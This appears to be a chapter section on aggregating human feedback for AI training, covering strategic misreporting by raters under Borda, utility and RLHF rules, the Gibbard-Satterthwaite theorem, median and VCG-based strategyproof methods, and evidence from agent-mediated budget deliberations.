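Even in direct discussion, participants talked to four AI agents that played other people, so the experiment did not compare agents with a human meeting. When the researchers asked about that comparison, opinion was evenly divided. Agents might do better on confidential topics, or on technical ones that few people have time to learn about, but the study did not test either kind.

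Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they would not have said, but one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". A participant's view could appear in what their agent said but not in the final budget. The researchers had also chosen the four priorities, so participants could not allocate money to a fifth.

A person's influence depended on how they instructed their agent. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents for simulated people and measured how close the group's final budget came to each person's own. If someone wanted to divide the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chose four equal shares, the similarity would be 80%, because 20% of the money would have to move to make the budgets match.

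People got closer to what they wanted when they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Telling the agent to exaggerate those numbers also helped, but less than having it state them plainly. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did agents based on Claude Opus 5, while those based on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent relied on logical argument or on personal stories made no significant difference.

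Giving each person one agent therefore does not guarantee equal influence. Some of these advantages come from the person's instructions and others from the design of the process, but none depends on how good the person's reasons are. The researchers suggest giving each agent a limited number of messages to use at any time, but they have not tested whether this would make influence more equal.

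## Can users gain influence by misreporting?

All the rules so far treat the preferences users report as their real ones. But users who know how a developer combines feedback may get a better result by reporting preferences they don't have. Even if a rule gives everyone equal weight, users who know how others will vote or can coordinate with them can then have more influence.

### A false ranking that pays

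Under the Borda count, A wins if all ten users are honest, and the four in the minority get a utility of 0. Their favourite, B, cannot win while the other six rank it last, so they do better by helping C. If all four falsely rank C first, C beats A by 14 points to 12, and their utility rises to 0.6.

The six can respond by falsely ranking C last.

| The six report | The four report | A | B | C | Winner |
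|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B (true) | B, C, A (true) | 12 | 8 | 10 | A |
| A, C, B (true) | C, B, A | 12 | 4 | 14 | C |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | 12 | 10 | 8 | A |
| A, B, C | B, C, A (true) | 12 | 14 | 4 | B |

The last row shows that if the six bury C while the four are honest, B wins, which is the worst result for the six. They can avoid this risk by coordinating so that three of them rank B second and three rank C second. Neither rival can then get more than 11 points, so A wins whatever the four report. The four also have to coordinate, because it takes three of them to make C win.

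The minority's lie replaces A with C, which raises average utility from 0.60 to 0.66. But in the false data, all ten users prefer C to B, so the developer has no sign that B is anyone's favourite.

Rules that use preference strength can be even easier to manipulate. Suppose the developer asks for utilities and picks the answer with the highest average. C wins if everyone is honest. But if one of the six claims C is worth 0, its average drops to 0.59 and A wins with 0.60. One of the four could reverse this by claiming C is worth 1. If all six claim C is worth 0, however, its average cannot exceed 0.40, so the majority wins when both groups exaggerate.

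Under the maximin rule, users can gain by appearing worse off than they are. If the six claim to value C at 0.5 instead of 0.7, the best lottery replaces its small chance of B with a small chance of A. The six's true utility rises from 0.64 to 0.73, while the four's falls from 0.64 to 0.55.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A rule is strategyproof if no user can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that this is very hard to achieve. Their theorem covers every rule that meets three conditions:

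- It picks a single winner from users' rankings.
- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- At least three options can win.

The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, which always pick one particular user's favourite. Every other rule has some situation in which a user can gain by misreporting, though the theorem does not show that misreporting usually helps. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof.

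One way to avoid this problem is to limit the rankings that users can have. If the options lie on a line and the rankings fit the pattern that prevents majority cycles, a rule can pick the median favourite. Users then cannot move the median closer to their own favourite by lying. For the ten users, however, the median favourite is A, so the four get nothing.

Gibbard also showed that a strategyproof rule that returns a lottery must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on one user's ranking or chooses between two fixed options. If the lottery must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, and there are at least three options, the rule must be a random dictatorship, which draws one user at random and picks the option they named. Users have no reason to lie, because a user's report matters only when that user is drawn, and they then get what they named. For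 the ten users, random dictatorship gives an average utility of 0.52 instead of 0.66.

Wojtowicz and colleagues note that random dictatorship is the only possibility only if users' preferences can vary widely enough. When utilities are weighted sums of known features, other rules are also strategyproof. For example, a system that repeatedly chooses between two options can settle each choice by a separate majority vote. Each vote then affects only one choice and can only push it toward the side the user voted for.

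People answer honestly under these rules partly because the strength of their preferences doesn't count, which can harm a minority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose nearly all the achievable welfare. The worst case occurs when a small group has a very strong preference that most other people weakly oppose.

### From voting to reward learning

Standard reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, so Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport. They infer this from the Borda count's known vulnerability to misreporting, not from observed behaviour. In pairwise data, the four raters in the minority would only have to pick C whenever they saw it next to B, and could answer honestly otherwise. But to know that this would help, they would need a rough idea of how everyone else was voting, and a rater who sees a few pairs chosen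 by the developer may not have one.

The incentive to misreport also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is strategyproof if raters never waver and the trained model faces the same mix of two-way choices as they did. Their analysis assumes the model picks each option with the probability that the fitted scores predict, instead of always picking the one with the higher score, so a small change in the data causes only a small change in behaviour. If raters waver, a rater can still gain influence by answering more decisively than they feel.

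*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately. It shows that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises the sum of raters' rewards is strategyproof, meaning that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the second method, a single rater who misreports can ruin the result for everyone else.

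Suppose one rater cares only about humour, the others care only about accuracy, and nobody cares about rhyme. One available response is accurate, and another rhymes throughout and contains a trace of humour but nothing accurate. If the first rater claims to care intensely about rhyme, the method picks the rhyming response. That rater gains only a trace of humour, while the others lose all the accuracy they wanted. The claimed preference has to outweigh those of all the other raters combined, so tightly limiting the size of each rater's weights would reduce the damage.

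Making honesty users' best strategy can also lower welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. They show that any such method would also give a strategyproof voting rule, then apply the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Their worst case is like the earlier example in which 100 users each had a different favourite but all valued a shared answer almost as much. The ten users lose far less welfare under random dictatorship.

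### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues then add assumptions that allow a method to be nearly strategyproof and still serve people well. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a separate list of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, since the data are limited.
3. Take the median weight across raters for each feature.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

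The median is less sensitive to exaggeration than the average. Suppose two raters give answer length a weight of 1 and three give it −1. The average is −0.2, but if one of the first two claims a weight of 5, the average rises to 0.6 and the system starts to favour long answers. The median is −1 in both cases.

Because the method estimates weights from limited data, a small incentive to lie remains:

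gain from misreporting ≤ roughly κ × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling n halves the limit.

The method assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the system can adjust each feature independently. Real features often conflict, as when a short answer cannot also be thorough. The developer also has to know which comparisons came from the same person.

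Under these assumptions, and with unlimited data, the best policy pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction of its median weight, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the result approaches the highest average utility as raters and comparisons increase, but their proof treats the median as converging to the average. That holds if raters' weights are distributed symmetrically. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the average is −0.6 and the median is 1, however many raters there are. The method would then follow the majority, even though the minority cares three times as much about the feature.

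### Charging people for their influence

Another approach is to penalise lying. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let raters divide 100% between the possible answers instead of picking one. In their example, one rater favours the first of two answers by 60–40, and all the others favour the second by 80–20. One rule they consider takes the lowest percentage that anyone gave each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Honest reports give the first answer 33%. If the lone rater claims to favour it by 87–13, the first answer gets the 60% that rater wanted, however many other raters there are.

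Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory that charges people for the harm their reports do to others:

charge = best total the others could have had − total the others actually get

Suppose the ten users' utilities are amounts of money and the developer maximises the reported total. One of the six can make A win by claiming that C is worth nothing to them. The other nine then get a total of 5 from A instead of 5.9 from C. The liar must pay this difference of 0.9 but gains only 0.3 from the switch, so lying leaves them 0.6 worse off than honesty.

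The guarantee covers people acting alone but not groups. If two of the six tell the same lie, each pays only 0.2 for the gain of 0.3. If all six tell it, none pays anything. Using charges also assumes that money matters equally to everyone. A poor user may give up a claim that a rich user would pay to press, which undermines equal weight in another way.

Somebody must also be able to collect the money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax raters or a company could reduce their pay. A company can do this with contractors, because it knows who they are and already pays them, but not with users who click a thumbs-up button for free. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that even ordinary quality controls, such as contracts and test questions with known answers, are not feasible for anonymous users.

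Developers can also pay raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such schemes as a way to obtain honest opinions when nobody can check them immediately. But a scheme that simply rewards agreement gives people with unusual views a reason to hide them.

### Limiting what a lie can achieve

A developer could instead accept that some lies will pay and limit their effect. The proportional method of Kim and colleagues does this for groups of users who share a favourite answer. Write w for the group's share of all users and u for the support its favourite has in its least successful comparison when everyone is honest. Whatever the group reports,

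probability of its favourite ≤ u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w) / 2

If u and w are both at most one half, the favourite's probability is also at most one half. Neither RLHF nor NLHF has such a guarantee.

For the four users, u and w are both 0.4, so they can raise B's probability to at most 40%. Honest reporting gives B 29%, and they can raise this to 40% by ranking A above C, which removes C from the lottery. But their utility would then fall from 0.46 to 0.40, because they lose C, the compromise. The bound limits how over-represented a group's favourite can become, but it doesn't make the method strategyproof, and a larger share for a group's favourite does not always leave the group better off.

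Kim and colleagues also used the MovieLens film rankings to calculate how much a group could raise its favourite film's probability of being recommended by misreporting. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF. Under their own method with s = 1, a moderate setting between proportionality and majority rule, it was less than 0.1 points. RLHF always recommends a single film, so its average probably reflects a few groups that could change the winner and many that could not.

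### Do real raters do this?

These results show what users could gain by misreporting, but not how often they do it. They come from proofs and calculations, and the MovieLens figures assume that a whole group misreports together. Exaggeration also helped in the budget discussions run by Anthis and colleagues, but the participants were AI agents speaking for simulated people.

Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that unreliable responses in real feedback can skew ratings in a consistent direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But people who lie strategically would probably give consistent answers, so this kind of filter would tend to keep them and might increase their influence.

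Paid raters may have more reason to please the developer than to steer the model. When OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, it used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Applicants who wanted the work had a reason to report the researchers' view instead of their own. Doing so would make the data look more unanimous than the raters were, but the cut-off alone does not show that any applicant did this.

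Ordinary users have more at stake in how a model behaves, and some can organise. Park and colleagues mention online ratings, where people may give extreme scores to pull the average toward their own view. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists protection against strategic feedback as an unsolved problem. Researchers could test directly how common such feedback is by asking people to judge the same responses twice, telling them on only one of those occasions that their answers will change a model they use.
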